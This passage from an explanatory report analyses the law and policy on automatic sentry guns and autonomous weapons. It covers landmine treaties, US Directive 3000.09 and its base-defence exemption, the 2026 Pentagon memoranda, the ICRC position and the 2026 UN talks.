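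The European Court of Human Rights considered a crude early automatic gun in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). East Germany had put mines along its border with West Germany and fixed devices to the fence that fired when someone disturbed a wire. Three former East German leaders argued that Germany had convicted them for acts that were legal at the time. The court rejected this argument and found that the mines and automatic devices flagrantly infringed fundamental rights, partly because their effect was automatic and indiscriminate. A modern gun with a camera can discriminate better than a wire, but this makes no difference if its software fires at everyone who enters a zone.

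It can be unclear whether the law of war or human rights law applies in the DMZ. The Korean armistice stopped the fighting without a peace treaty, but lawyers generally look at whether fighting is taking place. A defector who walks south when there is no fighting therefore has a strong claim to the protection of human rights law. By presuming that everyone in the DMZ is a combatant, Velez-Green treats the war as active even though there is no fighting on most nights.

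Even during an armed conflict, law enforcement rules rather than combat rules can govern an encounter at a fence. In 2018 Israel's government told the country's Supreme Court that law enforcement rules governed soldiers' fire at crowds of protesters along the Gaza fence, although the government considered Israel to be in an armed conflict with Hamas. If an armed raid begins, the applicable rules can change within minutes. Someone then has to change the guns' settings, and change them back when the raid ends.

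### Whether an automatic sentry gun is a landmine

A gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line works much like a landmine, but the treaties on mines do not cover it. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines a mine as a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground and to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. An anti-personnel mine is one that a person sets off and that will injure, disable or kill.

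On an ordinary reading, a fully automatic sentry gun is not a mine, even with a grenade launcher. It stands on the ground and a person's presence triggers it, but it fires bullets at someone who may be hundreds of metres away instead of exploding. The Super aEgis II with its optional grenade launcher is slightly closer to a mine because grenades explode, but nobody has placed the grenades on the ground for a victim to set off.

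The treaty's rules on triggering are more useful here than its definition of the weapon. A Claymore is a small directional mine that throws out steel balls. The treaty permits it if a soldier watches the target and sets it off, but prohibits it if the victim sets it off with a tripwire, even though the damage is the same. Approval mode resembles the soldier-fired Claymore, and fully automatic mode resembles the tripwire version. Veto mode is closer to the tripwire version, because the victim's approach starts the attack and the operator has to prevent it.

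The amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) also covers booby traps, which it defines as devices that kill or injure and function unexpectedly when someone approaches an apparently harmless object or performs an apparently safe act. A lawyer could argue that a hidden sentry gun fits this definition, because walking across an unmarked field is an apparently safe act and the gun functions unexpectedly. The argument would be weak for a visible turret that gives a spoken warning.

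Sentry guns also avoid some of the worst effects of mines. Soldiers can switch off or remove a gun, whereas a forgotten mine may kill a child thirty years after the war. However, a gun covers a much larger area than a mine and can fire many times.

Commanders could usefully adopt the CCW protocol's rule on anti-personnel mines. Mines that do not destroy and deactivate themselves must generally lie inside a marked area that is monitored by soldiers and protected by a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. The unmarked strip that The National described at the Gaza fence in 2010 would not have met this standard. The United States, Israel and South Korea have all accepted the protocol, but none has joined the 1997 treaty.

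### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

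The directive does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, the phrase requires neither manual control nor a human in the loop. A person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The commander's order for the invented base, with its time limit and sector of fire, could therefore count as the required judgment even if nobody looked at a particular target.

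American officials told a group of UN experts that an operator who only presses a button reflexively to approve the strikes a weapon recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). By this standard, an overloaded operator in approval mode may fall short of the directive despite approving every shot.

#### The exemption for base defence

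Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military can use them. A weapon that defends a base is exempt from this review if an operator supervises it and it engages only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. The base must also have people in it, and the weapon must be used for local defence against attacks that are urgent or large enough to overwhelm the defenders. The weapon can be located away from the base if it is networked with the base's defences.

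Purely semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. The directive applies only to American forces, but its categories would sort the weapons in the earlier examples as follows:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C-RAM gun in veto mode | No | Supervised defence of an occupied base against projectiles |
| Anti-drone turret with approval mode only | No | Operator selects each target |
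| Sentry gun against people with approval mode only | No | Operator selects each target |
| Sentry gun against people intended to work in veto mode | Yes | Targets are people |
| Drone that automatically strikes mortar teams | Yes | Targets include people |

The exemption is for intercepting attacks, so it does not cover a drone strike on a mortar's firing position after the bombs have landed, even if an official argues that the real target is the mortar, which is equipment.

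The third row is the most worrying because a gun aimed at people can avoid senior review as long as an operator approves each target, however many guns that operator has to watch. The department still has to test the gun, review its legality and train its operators, but the three officials would not have to ask whether those operators have time to judge each target.

The directive requires review of any gun intended to work in both approval mode and veto mode, even if its operators normally use only approval mode. A commander also needs specific approval before using an exempt weapon outside the exemption. For example, American troops who bought an automatic turret to shoot at drones would need this approval before letting it select people as targets.

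"Human judgment" can also cover several targets at once. The directive lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of aircraft. A general class, such as all tanks of one model, is not specific enough. One approval could therefore cover six identified attackers crossing a field together, but not everyone who crosses it that night.

#### How many weapons one person may supervise

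Directive 3000.09 limits neither utilisation nor the number of weapons per operator. Its nearest equivalent is its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must be designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The better reading of this definition is that supervision has to work under the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. A manufacturer could say that a stop button satisfies the definition, but in the earlier queue model, an operator with thirty guns would make most decisions too late to use a 30-second veto.

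Testers could enforce that reading without changing the directive, which already requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt. They would need to test the whole network at its planned staffing, with several attacks at once, because testing each turret separately would miss the effect of putting ten of them on one screen. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports this approach by arguing that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is part of the weapon and needs to be regulated as such.

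#### Changes since 2012 and possible waivers

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive also allowed supervised weapons to defend manned bases, but expressly excluded "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version has a similar effect because it limits the exemption to "materiel targets". It also extends the exemption to weapons that are not on the base they defend.

The older text barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting and engaging new targets by itself if it lost contact. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence, but a weapon designed to start choosing targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous and need senior review unless it was exempt.

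The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic asked the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. A waiver for urgency is reasonable when drones are hitting barracks, but a commander who is short of guards could call almost any need urgent.

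The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a commander orders a gun to fire at everyone who crosses a line and it kills a lost farmer, the gun has done what the commander intended. The death may be unlawful, but it might not appear in the statistics as a weapon failure.

### Whether the directive is still in force

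In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. There was no public sign of a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not mention a human in the loop. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of updating the rules quickly. He asked what would offset those risks if the new rules shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

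US law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department must also report to them every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The committees could ask for these reports to include the number of guns each operator supervises.

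The directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that engage targets without further input from an operator. Officials have sometimes described it as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, for example, quotes a defence official who said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The US military revised its general instructions for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current systems a human initiates the action. The document also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

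This would move targeting in general, not only urgent base defence, from approval mode towards veto mode. But the chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, recognises "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is hard to reconcile with automatic air defence, unless the department does not count the Phalanx's fixed rules about a target's speed and path as AI. The word "critical" is also ambiguous, since an officer could regard switching on a group of guns as critical and each later shot as routine.

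### The counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone equipment to American forces faster. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of a system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

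Ten days may be enough to review a gun almost identical to one already in service, but it is short for a new turret whose software can also recognise people, especially if the manufacturer has tested it only against drones. The ten days begin when the lawyers have the necessary information, so they could still ask for better tests first.

A change in staffing could require a new review despite the rule against repeated reviews. If one operator controlled two turrets during the original review, connecting ten identical turrets to the same console could be a material change. The operator would have less time for each target, which creates a new risk. The department would be wise to say so explicitly, because an official could easily conclude that identical guns need no further review.

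*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memorandum also requires reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov adds that a refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. Officials who have to justify every refusal, but perhaps not every approval, have a reason to approve doubtful cases, though delay can kill people if a base has no defence.

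*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's announcement as reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, says the memorandum leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged. The memorandum speeds up the delivery of weapons without giving operators new permission to fire. Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November, which according to Vincent mainly changed how completed legal reviews reach the department's lawyers.

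Faster approval makes monitoring after delivery more important, and the department's record there is mixed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that teaches the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so these figures cannot be applied directly to base defences.

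### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The ICRC wants a treaty that, like the base-defence exemption, distinguishes weapons by their targets, but it would impose a ban where the American directive requires a review. Anews reported that after the November 2026 talks the ICRC again urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions, set out in its 2021 position, include limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use and the number of attacks, as well as effective human supervision.

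Under these proposals, an army could keep C-RAM in veto mode within set limits but could not let a sentry gun select and shoot people. A gun in approval mode would fall outside the ban, because a person makes the final selection. The proposals are clear about automatic fire but do not specify how much time an operator needs for approval to count as human control.

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2025, the chair of the convention's expert group circulated a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term campaigners use. The draft also listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways to maintain control. A limit on scale could cover the number of guns per operator, but the draft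 gave no figure. In 2026, the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the final text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

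About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, which suggests that negotiating an instrument has more support than adopting a binding treaty soon.

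Human Rights Watch reported that in 2021 China wanted to prohibit the use of these weapons but not their development, and that India was among the countries that blocked negotiations that year. South Korea and Israel had consistently resisted calls for a binding instrument as of 2023, according to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Britain's military policy requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That phrase is as open to interpretation as the American one.

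The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single country can block a text. Supporters of a ban could write a treaty outside the convention, as was done for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and South Korea and Israel have stayed out of the landmine treaty.
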